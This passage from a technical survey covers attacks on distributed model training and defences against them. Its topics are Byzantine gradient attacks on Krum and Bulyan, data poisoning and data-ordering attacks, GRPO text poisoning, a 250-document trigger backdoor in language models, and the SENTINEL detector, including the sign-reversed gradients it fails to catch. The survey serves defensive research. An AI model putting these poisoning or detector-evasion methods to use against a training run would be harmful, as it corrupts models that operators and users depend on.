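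Krum and similar rules measure the distance between whole gradients, so they can't distinguish a gradient that is slightly off in every coordinate from one that is badly off in a single coordinate. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) introduced an attack that exploits this.

Their digit classifier has about 80,000 weights. If honest gradients typically differ from their average by 1 in each weight, a typical one lies $\sqrt{80{,}000}$, or about 283, from the average. An attacker can copy the average, add 283 to the entry for one weight, and submit a gradient that is no farther from the average than a typical honest one. The attacker can estimate the average from its own data, so it doesn't need to see the honest gradients.

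This attack can do harm without breaking the descent condition. If the true gradient for the chosen weight is close to zero, the inner product stays positive, and the harm comes from the last term of the inequality because the update is far too long in one direction. That term grows with the square of the learning rate, which is consistent with the experiments, where the results depended on the learning rate.

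To test Krum, the team trained the classifier with 30 honest and 27 Byzantine workers and stopped the attack after 50 updates (which they call epochs). The model was still useless 950 clean updates later. A rule that picks the contribution with the smallest total distance to the others failed in the same way. A short, deliberate attack can therefore ruin a run, although here the attacker controlled nearly half the workers and the learning rate was high. In another experiment with nine bad workers out of 39, Krum failed at that learning rate but withstood the attack at a fifth of it, though training was slower.

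This is consistent with the proof that Krum converges, which guarantees only that the gradient becomes small. A useless model can also have a small gradient. For example, many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If an attack shifts a unit's threshold so far that its input is negative for every example, the gradient for that unit's weights is exactly zero. Gradient updates then no longer change those weights, even though the unit contributes nothing.

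El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan to close this gap. For each weight, its final step averages only the values closest to the median, so an attacker can no longer push a single weight far off. In their tests, Bulyan did as well as averaging the honest gradients alone. A year later, Baruch and colleagues got past it with an attack that shifted all the weights at once, each within the permitted range.

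### How small biases add up

A random error of typical size $s$ in each update adds up to about $s\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A constant bias $b$ adds up to $bT$. If the bias is 1% of the noise, the two are equal when

$$0.01\,s\,T=s\sqrt{T}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad T=10{,}000$$

After that, the bias dominates. One worker out of 100 can cause a bias this large by shifting its contribution only a tenth of a standard deviation, since averaging reduces the noise tenfold and the shift a hundredfold.

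If the loss curves upwards, the weights don't drift forever, because the honest gradient grows until it cancels the bias $b$. For the quadratic loss $\tfrac{h}{2}\theta^2$, this happens at a distance $b/h$ from the minimum, where the loss is $b^2/2h$ too high. Engineers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of a run, which shrinks the random fluctuations in the weights but not this excess loss, because $b^2/2h$ doesn't depend on the learning rate. The run therefore doesn't converge to the minimum, and the gap is larger when the loss is flatter.

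Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that no rule can avoid this if it looks at each step separately. Let $\delta$ be the share of Byzantine workers, $\sigma$ the noise in one worker's gradient and $\mu$ the smallest curvature of the loss. For any such rule there is a simple bowl-shaped problem on which the final loss is too high by an amount of order

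$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

however long training continues, provided there are enough workers. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all fall under the theorem.

For example, suppose the server receives 100 values, of which 90 are 0 and ten are 3.2. Ten attackers may have sent the 3.2s, in which case the true gradient is 0. Or everyone may be honest and large gradients rare but genuine, in which case the true gradient is about 0.32. The list is the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the list must give the same estimate, which is wrong in at least one of them.

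Over many steps, however, a rule that keeps a record of what each worker sent can tell the two cases apart. Rare but genuine gradients come from different workers each time, while the poisoned ones always come from the same ten.

### Momentum on each worker

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is for each worker to average its own gradients over time and send the average. At step $t$, worker $i$ sends

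$$m_{t,i}=(1-\beta)\,g_{t,i}+\beta\,m_{t-1,i}$$

Adam computes the same kind of average, but only after the workers' contributions have been merged, so its average can't be used to compare workers. Here the server receives each worker's average separately and combines them with a robust rule, centred clipping, which uses the previous step's result as its reference point.

A Byzantine worker can still send anything when momentum is used, but it has less noise to hide in. Momentum multiplies the standard deviation of honest contributions by $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$, which is 0.23 for $\beta=0.9$ and 0.07 for $\beta=0.99$. In the example with fifty workers and $\beta=0.99$, a colluder that still sends −0.9 is 14 standard deviations from the honest mean. If the colluders move to one new standard deviation below the mean, the plain average is 0.083 and the weight moves the right way again.

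With worker momentum and any sufficiently robust rule, they prove that the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over $T$ steps by $n$ workers, is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\delta\right)}$$

This bound goes to zero as $T$ grows, so attackers whose updates stay within the noise can delay training but can't stop it from eventually reaching a flat region. With 50 workers, raising the share of attackers from zero to 10% multiplies the term in brackets by six, so training needs about six times as many steps to reach the same bound. Adding more workers barely helps if the share of attackers, $\delta$, stays the same.

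In their tests on CIFAR-10, centred clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy of training without attackers. Of the 25 workers, 5 were attackers, or 11 for reversed gradients, while the proof for centred clipping covers at most 10%. The proof also assumes that the honest workers draw from the same data and that the Byzantine workers stay the same throughout. If attackers could change identities at every step, memory would be useless. Attackers did change at every step in Xie and colleagues' experiment, although an operator could prevent this by registering participants. The proof again guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, and the attack on a single weight showed that a model can still be useless when it does.

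Attackers can also adapt to centred clipping. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) points out that the server broadcasts the momentum this defence uses as its reference point. An attacker can therefore place its errors relative to that point, and attacks redesigned to do this got past the defence.

### When honest workers have different data

The momentum defence relies on honest workers sending similar updates once their noise has averaged out. If they hold different data, their updates never fully match, and a Byzantine worker can send exactly what an honest worker with unusual data would send.

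Suppose ten workers, two of whom may be bad, train a single weight without any noise. Workers 1 and 2 report gradients that pull the weight towards 1, and the other eight report gradients that pull it towards 0. If workers 9 and 10 are bad, the best weight for the data of the honest workers, 1 to 8, is $2/8=0.25$. If workers 1 and 2 are bad, the best weight is 0. Every message is the same in both cases at every step, so remembering past messages or training for longer can't reveal which workers are bad. The weight with the smallest worst-case error is 0.125, which is off by 0.125 in both cases.

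Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, used a pair of scenarios like this to prove a limit for all algorithms. They describe the disagreement among the honest workers by two numbers, $G$ and $B$, for which

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert\nabla L_i-\nabla L_S\rVert^2\le G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla L_S\rVert^2$$

$S$ is the set of honest workers, $L_i$ is the loss on worker $i$'s data and $L_S$ is the average of those losses. $G$ measures how much the honest workers' gradients still disagree when their average is zero, and $B$ measures how fast the disagreement grows with the average gradient. For example, if one worker's gradient is $\theta$ and the other's is always 0, then $G=0$ and $B=1$.

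For $f$ bad workers out of $n$, an algorithm can guarantee a limited error only if

$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

and even then the final loss can be too high by at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

In the example with ten workers, $B$ is 0, $\mu$ is 1 and $G^2$ is at most 0.1875, so the bound is 0.0078, which is exactly the excess loss of the compromise at 0.125.

The first condition lowers the share of bad workers at which no guarantee is possible. That share is one half for $B=0$, one third for $B=1$ and one sixth for $B=2$. The error also grows quickly as the share of bad workers approaches this limit. With ten workers and $B=1$, the fraction that multiplies $G^2/8\mu$ is 0.14 for one bad worker, 0.5 for two and 3 for three, and with four there is no guarantee. Allouah and colleagues show that a robust form of gradient descent comes within a constant factor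 of the bound, so no other rule could reduce the error by more than that factor.

In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) analysed a method in which the workers send momentum and the server scales the combined vector to a fixed length. Their theory covers losses like those of neural networks, where the curvature can grow with the gradient, as it does for $\theta^4/4$. The fixed length prevents the runaway steps that such losses can cause. After $K$ steps, the smallest expected length of the true gradient is at most a term of order $K^{-1/4}$ plus a constant $4\kappa\zeta$, where $\kappa$ measures the weakness of the aggregation rule and $\zeta$ the difference between the honest workers' data.

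If all workers draw from the same data, $\zeta$ is zero and the constant vanishes. The error floor therefore matters little in a data centre where every worker reads from one shuffled pool, and much more when participants bring their own data. (The choice of data can also be an attack in itself, which is a separate question.)

### What is known about language models

Most of the experiments above used image classifiers with at most about a million weights. Bolatov and colleagues also trained a tiny GPT model that predicts text one character at a time. They report that their method withstood several attacks, including the one by Baruch and colleagues, better than momentum methods without the fixed step length.

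*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) studies malicious participants in joint fine-tuning after pretraining. The original weights stay frozen and training changes only small added components, so an attack can damage those components but not the original model.

*Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (2026) extends the problem of differing data to training on human preferences. A community that sincerely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation could produce the same gradients. The paper suggests comparing updates with those of a few trusted participants, but says this would only make attacks harder, because the ambiguity would remain.

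It is hard to say how the image results would carry over to pretraining a large language model. The effect of an attack hidden in the noise depends on how noisy each worker's gradient is. If every worker in the fifty-worker example processed a batch 100 times larger, the standard deviation would fall from 1 to 0.1, and colluders sending values one standard deviation below the mean would leave the average at 0.076 instead of −0.14.

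Adam, however, could help the attacker, because it rescales each weight's gradient and can turn a small but steady bias into large steps. In the original example with plain averaging, Adam would move the weight in the right direction by roughly 0.6 times the learning rate per step without the attack, and in the wrong direction by roughly 0.7 times the learning rate with it. Gradient clipping would not prevent this, because the gradient's length is normal.

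### How much an attacker has to know

A common objection is that these attackers know too much. Xie and colleagues let the Byzantine workers see every honest gradient, and *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) still assumes an attacker who knows all the participants' data. This is the right assumption for a proof of safety, since a defence that survives an all-knowing attacker also survives a weaker one, but it could be misleading as a guide to how dangerous an attack is in practice.

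Lacking this knowledge weakens the attacks less than one might expect. The attack of Baruch and colleagues uses only the colluders' own data. To reverse the gradient, colluders must estimate it, and their estimate can be poor for a single noisy weight. In the example with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, twelve colluders who pool one step's gradients would get the sign right only about 64% of the time. But they can improve their estimate by averaging over many steps, as the momentum defence does, and all-reduce gives every worker the combined gradient after each step.

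Enough colluding workers are harder to obtain. Apart from Krum's failure with 5%, the attacks in these experiments mostly used between 20% and 48% of the workers. An outsider who breaks into a few machines in a company's data centre would control a far smaller share, and independent hardware faults aren't coordinated. In a run that anyone can join, one person could reach that share by registering many times under different names, unless the operator checks identities or makes each registration expensive.

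## Can corrupted data do what corrupted gradients do?

Corrupted data can wreck a training run, but this usually takes a large share of bad data or an attacker who can follow the run closely. A malicious worker can send any vector as its gradient, but someone who controls only the data is limited to gradients that some set of examples produces at the current weights. The training code then averages those gradients with everyone else's and clips the result.

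### What an example can do to the gradient

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) notes that a worker that can send any gradient can imitate any data attack by sending the gradients of the bad data. Whether bad data can imitate a gradient attack depends on the model and on which examples count as valid.

For a classifier with one weight $\theta$, an input $x$ between 0 and 1, and a label $y$ that is 0 or 1, the gradient of the usual loss is $(p-y)\,x$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives label 1. This gradient always lies between −1 and 1. In the earlier example with ten workers, the attacker sent −59 to pull the average down to −5. If the attacker can only corrupt its data, the limit on valid inputs keeps its gradient at −1 or above, so the average stays at 0.8 or more, just as if each contribution had been clipped before averaging.

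A model that predicts a number instead of a class can be much easier to attack. With the squared-error loss $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$, the gradient is $(\theta x-y)\,x$. If $y$ can be any number, a single example with $x=1$ and $y=\theta+59$ produces a gradient of exactly −59.

Deep networks fall in between, because their gradients can be very large but examples can't produce gradients in every direction. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) point out in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* that a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains only 3,072 numbers. One network they attacked has 1.6 million weights, so an attacker would need about 520 images to control as many numbers as there are weights. Even then, there might be no set of images that produces the gradient the attacker wants.

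Averaging over the batch is a further obstacle. If a share $\alpha$ of the examples is poisoned, the clean examples have an average gradient $g$ and the poisoned ones have an average gradient $q$, the combined gradient is

$$(1-\alpha)\,g+\alpha\,q$$

To reverse the average gradient, $q$ has to point against $g$ and be more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times as long. That means more than 9 times as long if 10% of the data is poisoned, and more than 99 times if 1% is. Clean gradients partly cancel in the average, so one example's gradient can be much longer than $g$, which makes these ratios easier to reach. Clipping the average afterwards doesn't undo a reversal. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) derives a related threshold, the share of poisoned data below which no attack can make training end at a chosen set of weights.

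Bad text is also unlikely to cause overflow directly. Tokens come from a fixed list, so text can't contain an infinite value or a NaN, although a file of sensor readings can.

### Where data and gradients are equally powerful

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that the two attacks are equally powerful in one setting, personalised federated learning. Each user $n$ keeps a private dataset $D_n$ and fits a personal model $\theta_n$ to it, while a shared model $\rho$ stays close to all the personal ones. Training minimises

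$$\sum_n \mathcal L_n(\theta_n,D_n)+\lambda\sum_n\lVert\rho-\theta_n\rVert^2$$

and each user sends the gradient of its own distance term with respect to $\rho$.

Suppose an attacker wants $\rho$ to end at a particular target. According to the theorem, a gradient attack can achieve this if and only if some dataset can bring $\rho$ as close to the target as the attacker likes. The theorem makes these assumptions:

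- Every user's loss is convex.
- The learning rate is constant.
- The attacker's gradients settle at a fixed value.
- A user who supplies enough honest data gets back a personal model as close as desired to the one that labelled the data, with high probability and whatever the other users do.

The last assumption lets the attacker turn a gradient into data. Suppose ten honest users have so much data that their personal models stay at 0, and an attacker wants $\rho$ to be 1. At $\rho=1$ each honest user sends a gradient of $2\lambda$, so the attacker has to send $-20\lambda$ to keep $\rho$ there. An honest user whose personal model was 11 would send the same gradient, since $2\lambda(1-11)=-20\lambda$. The attacker therefore labels a large number of examples with a model whose weight is 11, and training on them brings its personal model close to 11.

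The researchers tried this on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the shared model to read every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2 and so on. The attack succeeded with 2,000 artificial images, but these had pixel values outside the normal range. With valid pixels, it needed considerably more images. In linear regression, a single example can be enough, but its input has to grow with the number of users and its label with the square of that number, so a basic outlier check could catch it.

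Because of the equivalence, some limits on Byzantine robustness also apply to bad data. With $F$ bad users out of $N$, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between $\rho$ and the honest average is less than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between two honest users. With two bad users out of ten, this limit is a quarter of the largest disagreement.

The theorem describes where training ends, so it doesn't cover a short corrupted interval or an attack that makes training diverge. It also doesn't carry over directly to deep networks. Their losses aren't convex, and swapping two neurons together with their connections changes the weights but not the function the network computes, so no amount of honest data can make training recover one particular set of weights. Farhadkhani and colleagues say the result can still apply when only the last layer of an already trained network is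 being trained, provided the attacker can create inputs that produce any chosen values in the layer before it.

A data attack that matches a gradient attack in one respect can still be weaker in another. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that for some data distributions, the worst Byzantine attack harms performance on new data more than the worst data attack does.

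### Searching for images that match a gradient

Bouaziz and colleagues tested how well corrupted data can reproduce the effects of corrupted gradients in deep networks. At every step, their attacker computed a harmful gradient and then adjusted the pixels of some images until their gradient resembled it. The method comes from privacy research, where an attacker reconstructs someone's training images from the gradients they sent. Those gradients certainly have matching images, since they were computed from real ones, but a harmful gradient may have no match.

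They attacked a convolutional network with 1.6 million weights and a small vision transformer, both trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The table lists the convolutional network's best accuracy on held-out images under Baruch and colleagues' attack, which shifts each weight's gradient by some number of standard deviations. Random guessing gives 10%, and clean training with Adam reached 67%.

| Training method | Poisoned share | Attacker sends gradients | Attacker sends images |
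|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, plain average | 1% | 10% | three of four runs diverged |
| Adam, plain average | 1% | 10% | 66% |
| Adam, plain average | 20% | 10% | 62% |

With 1% of images poisoned, only one of the three attacks reduced a network to random guessing, and only with SGD. At that share, images meant to reverse the gradient did little more than slow training, as the 99-to-1 calculation would suggest. With Adam, the convolutional network never collapsed under poisoned images, though at 20% its accuracy peaked after 22 passes through the data instead of 4. The vision transformer, also trained with Adam, became unusable under two of the attacks, but only with larger shares of poisoned images.

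The robust aggregation rule Multi-Krum helped but did not stop the attack. Accuracy still fell sharply when 5% of the images were poisoned, even with a version of the rule that should tolerate 10%.

The attacker in these experiments had to know the current weights, the optimiser and the aggregation rule. It also needed data similar to the training set and had to add new images to every batch without seeing the clean images already there. Bouaziz and colleagues call this impractical for now. These conditions don't fit someone who plants files on the web months before training begins. But a worker in an open training run already has the current weights, and in some runs it also chooses its own data. Such a worker could usually send a false gradient directly, so it would need poisoned data mainly if the operator recomputed gradients to check them. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that a data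 attacker can prove it did every computation correctly.

In a toy problem, a single step on corrupted data can ruin a trained network. Bouaziz and colleagues trained a small network to classify points in a square, then took one more step with mislabelled copies of a single point added to the data. When the copies made up 10% of the data, the most damaging choice of point reduced the network's accuracy almost to that of random guessing.

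### Clean data in a harmful order

An attacker can disrupt training by reordering the data, without altering any of it. SGD assumes that batches are random, so that the gradient of a batch equals, on average, the gradient of the whole dataset. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) broke this assumption in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* by choosing the order in which a model saw clean examples.

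Suppose a single weight starts at 0. Half the examples pull it towards 1, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, and the other half pull it towards −1. If every batch contains equal numbers of both, the weight stays at 0, which minimises the average loss. If the first 50 batches contain only examples of the first kind and the next 50 contain only the second, then with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight climbs to 0.995 and then falls to −0.99. Every example was correct and was used once, but the weight ended almost as far from 0 as the examples could pull it.

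The order matters because each gradient depends on the weights that earlier steps left behind. Over $N$ batches with learning rate $\eta$, the weights end at approximately

$$\theta_1-\eta\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla L_j(\theta_1)+\eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1)$$

Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches, because it multiplies each batch's curvature by the gradients of the batches before it.

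In the experiments, the attacker controlled data delivery but had no access to the model, so it trained a smaller model on the same batches and sorted the examples by the smaller model's loss on them. The table gives the ranges of test accuracy across four ways of sorting.

| Order of the data | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | AG News (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91% | 76% | 91% |
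| Whole batches reordered | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Examples moved between batches | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

Moving examples between batches did far more harm than reordering the batches, presumably because it makes each batch unrepresentative, whereas reordered batches are still random samples. The attacked models' image scores, though low, overstate how well they did under attack, because the scores come from the first epoch (one pass through the data), when the attacker was still only observing. In nearly all later epochs, the models did little better than guessing.

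When Shumailov and colleagues changed the data order only in the tenth epoch, the CIFAR-10 model was still worse more than 90 epochs later. The most harmful order filled each batch with examples of just one class, which could also happen by accident if someone forgot to shuffle a dataset sorted by class.

In a synchronised run, random examples from the other workers would dilute one worker's badly ordered examples, but a faulty data loader that serves every worker would affect the entire batch.

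### When workers exchange text

In some decentralised reinforcement learning, data is all that the workers exchange. Their models write answers to a set of questions, the workers share the answers as text, and each worker trains its own copy on all of them. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied attacks on this arrangement with a method called GRPO. GRPO compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards for the same question:

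$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If three of twelve answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, each correct answer gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in a high-scoring answer more likely, including tokens unrelated to its correctness. An attacker can therefore get unwanted content reinforced by adding it to an answer that still earns the reward.

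With one malicious participant out of four, the honest models soon reproduced the unwanted content in more than half of their answers. The team then tested two filters, one that rejected text the shared model would have been unlikely to write and one that used a separate language model to judge each answer. The first filter stopped all but one of the attacks that targeted specific content. The second stopped them all, but it took a while to suppress the one that the first had missed.

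Neither filter stopped an attack meant only to make the model less efficient, which taught honest models to write answers more than twice as long as before. Long answers can be legitimate, so there was no good reason to filter them out, and Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit instead. The answers remained correct, so the attack raises the cost of using the model but isn't training collapse. The reward probably makes collapse harder to cause, because wrong answers earn a low score and training steers the model away from them.

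### Why 250 documents don't ruin a model

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) needed only 250 poisoned documents to make a language model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The same number worked for every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. For the largest, the documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

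This is a backdoor rather than a collapse, because the models still wrote coherent text without the trigger. In separate tests, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and without it the model kept to English.

The difference probably comes down to what the clean data opposes. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so its gradients do little to prevent the model from learning what follows it. A poisoned update that damages ordinary performance has to overcome the clean gradients, which pull the other way at every step. That would explain why a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents while general damage depends on their share. (Clean gradients do have some effect on backdoors, since further training on clean data slowly weakened the language switch.)

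### When data alone wrecks a run

Enough random tokens in the training data can also make a language model's training diverge. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) mixed random tokens into clean text and trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion weights, repeating each experiment with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its earlier minimum for at least 600 steps, which is a broader definition than loss growing without bound. None of the runs on clean text alone diverged.

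With 540 million weights, no run diverged when 30% of the tokens were noise, and every run did at 70%. Deeper models diverged more easily. One with 35 layers diverged in three of 20 runs at only 5% noise. Runs diverged even though the training code used AdamW and clipped gradients to a norm of 1.

Noise made of random tokens drawn from a set of only five did more harm than noise drawn from the full vocabulary of 200,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why Ru and colleagues (2025), who used the full vocabulary, found only modest increases in loss.

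Adding QK-layernorm to the model prevented all the divergences, even at 70% noise. It normalises the queries and keys so that attention scores can't grow too large. But even among runs that never diverged, those with more noise ended with a higher loss on clean text.

The harm from accidental corruption depends mainly on how much of the batch it reaches. If one worker out of 100 reads nothing but noise, the noise makes up 1% of the batch, less than the 5% that sometimes ruined the deepest model. A bug in the software that prepares every worker's data can corrupt the whole batch, and no aggregation rule can correct that. A deliberate attacker can succeed with a much smaller share of bad examples, or none at all, but must see the weights at every step or control the order of the data.

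It is less clear how long the corruption has to last. In the noise experiments it lasted for the whole run, and the earliest divergence in the smaller models came around step 1,000. The attack on data order lasted one epoch. That is short for an image classifier that trains for 100 epochs, but it can be most of pretraining for a language model, which often reads most of its data only once.

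## What changes when the model is split into stages or workers synchronise only now and then?

When a model is split into stages, one bad worker can corrupt the calculations of honest workers before any averaging takes place. When workers synchronise only now and then, an error stays with the worker that made it until the end of the round, when that worker's whole output enters the shared model as a single vector. Training over the internet often uses one or both arrangements, because participants' machines may be too small for the whole model and their connections too slow to exchange gradients at every step.

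### How an error travels between stages

In a pipeline, each worker holds one stage of the model. It sends its outputs, called activations, to the next stage and sends activation gradients back to the previous one. These gradients measure how fast the loss would change with each activation the worker received. Large runs use several pipelines in parallel on different examples, and workers that hold the same stage average their weight gradients.

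In a simple example, a pipeline has three workers that each multiply their input by a single weight. All three weights are 1, the pipeline's input is 1, and the loss is half the squared difference between the pipeline's output and a target of 0.9.

| What goes wrong | Output | Gradient for weight 1 | Gradient for weight 2 | Gradient for weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
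| Worker 1 sends 10 forward instead of 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 91 | 91 |
| Worker 1 sends 0 forward instead of 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker 3 sends 1 back instead of 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

When worker 1 sends 10, the other two workers still calculate correctly, but their gradients are 910 times too large. The gradient for weight 1 is also wrong, because the output has moved away from the target. A bad activation therefore affects every stage, while a bad activation gradient affects only the stages before it. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues add in *SENTINEL* (2026) that activations are usually orders of magnitude larger than activation gradients, so tampering with activations can introduce larger errors.

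### Why robust averaging misses the error

The median and similar rules need several versions of the same quantity. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) points out that a worker in a pipeline receives only what the previous worker sends, and that many projects have the resources for only one pipeline. If the previous worker sends all zeros, an honest worker has nothing to compare them with.

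Adding pipelines doesn't solve this, because each one handles different text. If one pipeline is processing a recipe and another a court ruling, their activations should differ, and the median of the two sets would be useless to the next stage.

A robust rule can still compare the weight gradients of workers that hold the same stage. But a bad activation contaminates the weight gradients of a whole pipeline, so a few attackers can leave every stage without a clean majority. If 128 workers form eight pipelines of 16 stages, and six workers in random positions send bad activations, they hit about 4.5 pipelines on average. Fewer than 5% of the workers then spoil about half of the gradients at every stage, which is more than any robust rule can handle.

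Honest workers also produce bad gradients, so a check on each worker's output can flag the wrong one. Errors sometimes grow from layer to layer, so the attacker's output may stay below the alarm threshold while the output of honest workers several stages later exceeds it. Dolatabadi and colleagues call this the cascading effect.

Lu and colleagues propose the most direct remedy, which is to have a second worker repeat each calculation and compare the results. This is reliable, but Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that it would halve the speed of one of their runs, from 12,966 tokens per second to 6,483.

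### A detector between the stages

SENTINEL avoids the duplicate work by looking for statistically unusual activations and gradients. It places trusted machines, called verifiers, between the stages, and all messages pass through them. The verifiers check the activations at each stage as follows.

1. The verifier keeps a running average of the activations from all $d$ workers that hold the stage. With $h_{t,r}$ for the activations from worker $r$ at step $t$,

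$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\frac1d\sum_{r=1}^{d}h_{t,r}$$

2. It measures how far each worker's new activations are from $m_{t-1}$. It uses four measures: the average absolute difference, a squared distance after both vectors are standardised, the share of values whose sign differs, and a comparison of how the values are distributed.
3. It compares each result with those of recent honest submissions. If half of these lie between 0.9 and 1.1, with a median of 1.0, the usual statistical rule flags anything at least 1.5 times that spread from the median, here below 0.7 or above 1.3. The software adjusts the factor of 1.5 to keep false alarms rare.
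4. If any of the four results is out of range, the verifier flags the worker and leaves its activations out of the running average.

The check on activation gradients works the same way. The average combines activations from different texts, so it couldn't replace a missing activation, but it is a good enough reference for what ordinary activations look like.

The verifier that raises an alarm warns the ones after it, which then treat later anomalies in that batch as consequences of the first, to avoid blaming honest workers. In the backward pass, the verifiers send the affected workers a stored average gradient in place of the real one, so training continues and the attacker gets no sign that it has been caught. A worker is banned after five violations, or after one if the deviation exceeds 100 times the threshold. One violation lapses after 100 clean steps.

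Dolatabadi and colleagues tested this on a language model of 0.6 billion weights, with 128 workers in eight pipelines of 16 stages. At each stage open to attack, a quarter of the workers were malicious, and a quarter of the malicious workers attacked at any one time. Training lasted 5,000 steps, with only honest workers for the first 1,000. The table gives the final validation loss under several attacks, compared with 3.82 without any attack.

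| What the attackers sent | As activations, no checks | As activations, SENTINEL | As gradients, no checks | As gradients, SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.83 |
| All ones | 7.78 | 3.82 | 10.63 | 3.82 |
| Random values | 7.78 | 3.83 | 9.60 | 3.82 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Noise of a normal size | 7.68 | 3.83 | 4.18 | 3.94 |
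| Correct values with every sign reversed | 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Correct values with 1% of signs reversed | 4.67 | 3.83 | 3.98 | 3.99 |

Zeroed activations did the most damage. The resulting loss of 11.76 is what the model would get by giving every token the same probability, if it used the standard Llama 3 vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Zeros sent as gradients did little harm because they only deprive the earlier stages in a few pipelines of information. A gradient of all ones is far more harmful because real activation gradients are tiny.

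One attack sends noise of a normal size. It adapts the attack by Baruch and colleagues, which shifts gradients by an amount that could pass for ordinary noise in honest workers' gradients. When attackers sent the noise between stages as activations, the loss rose to 7.68, but SENTINEL banned them within about seven steps. When they sent it as gradients, SENTINEL took about 210 steps on average to ban an attacker and caught only 79% of them.

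### What the detector missed

SENTINEL caught none of the attackers who reversed the signs of gradients, probably because honest activation gradients vary around zero from batch to batch, so a reversed gradient looks like an honest one. Reversed activations are easier to spot because activations tend to keep the same sign.

Reversed gradients also did little damage, since few pipelines carried them at once. If one of eight equal contributions points backwards, the average still has three quarters of its normal length. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that attacks too weak to detect have a limited effect on training, but the effect is still measurable. With 1% of gradient signs reversed, the final loss was 0.17 above normal, or about 19% higher perplexity, while repeated SENTINEL runs with different random seeds varied by less than 0.01. Their theorem allows for such a gap because it guarantees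 only that training ends near a flat region of the loss, at a distance proportional to the detection threshold.

Several further tests changed the conditions:

- When the verifiers compared activations only with the current step's average, more than three quarters of the workers they flagged were honest, and the loss ended at 6.25. The history in the running average is therefore essential.
- When attackers knew the method and kept their values close to an old running average while drifting in a fixed direction, SENTINEL caught all of them.
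- With up to 60% of the malicious workers attacking at once, detection held up. Beyond that, false alarms rose sharply.
- With a model of about 4 billion weights and 176 workers, SENTINEL caught only 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71 compared with 3.67 for a clean run.

SENTINEL assumes that the verifiers and the workers holding the first and last layers are honest, and that the operator has enough honest machines for the warm-up. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider this realistic because SWARM, a system for training over unreliable machines, already uses centrally run coordinators that could act as verifiers. They estimate that a coordinator costs $0.15 per hour and a worker $1.21. SENTINEL does not cover dishonesty during the averaging of weight gradients, which requires a robust rule as well. When they added Krum or Bulyan on one dataset, the loss under attack was 3.87 or 3.88,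 compared with 3.83 for SENTINEL alone.

Fewer than half of the workers at every stage may be malicious, which is a stricter condition than an honest majority overall. If 32 of the 128 workers are malicious and the operator assigns them to stages at random, there is a chance of over 80% that at least one stage has four or more bad workers out of eight. The experiments avoided this by fixing the share at each stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment is safe with probability $1-\epsilon$ if the number of malicious workers is at most

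$$\frac{dp}{2}-p\sqrt{\frac d2\ln\frac p\epsilon}$$

for $p$ stages with $d$ workers each. With $p=16$, $d=8$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this number is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a run of this shape. With 100 workers per stage it allows 492 malicious workers out of 1,600, or 31%.

### A round of local steps

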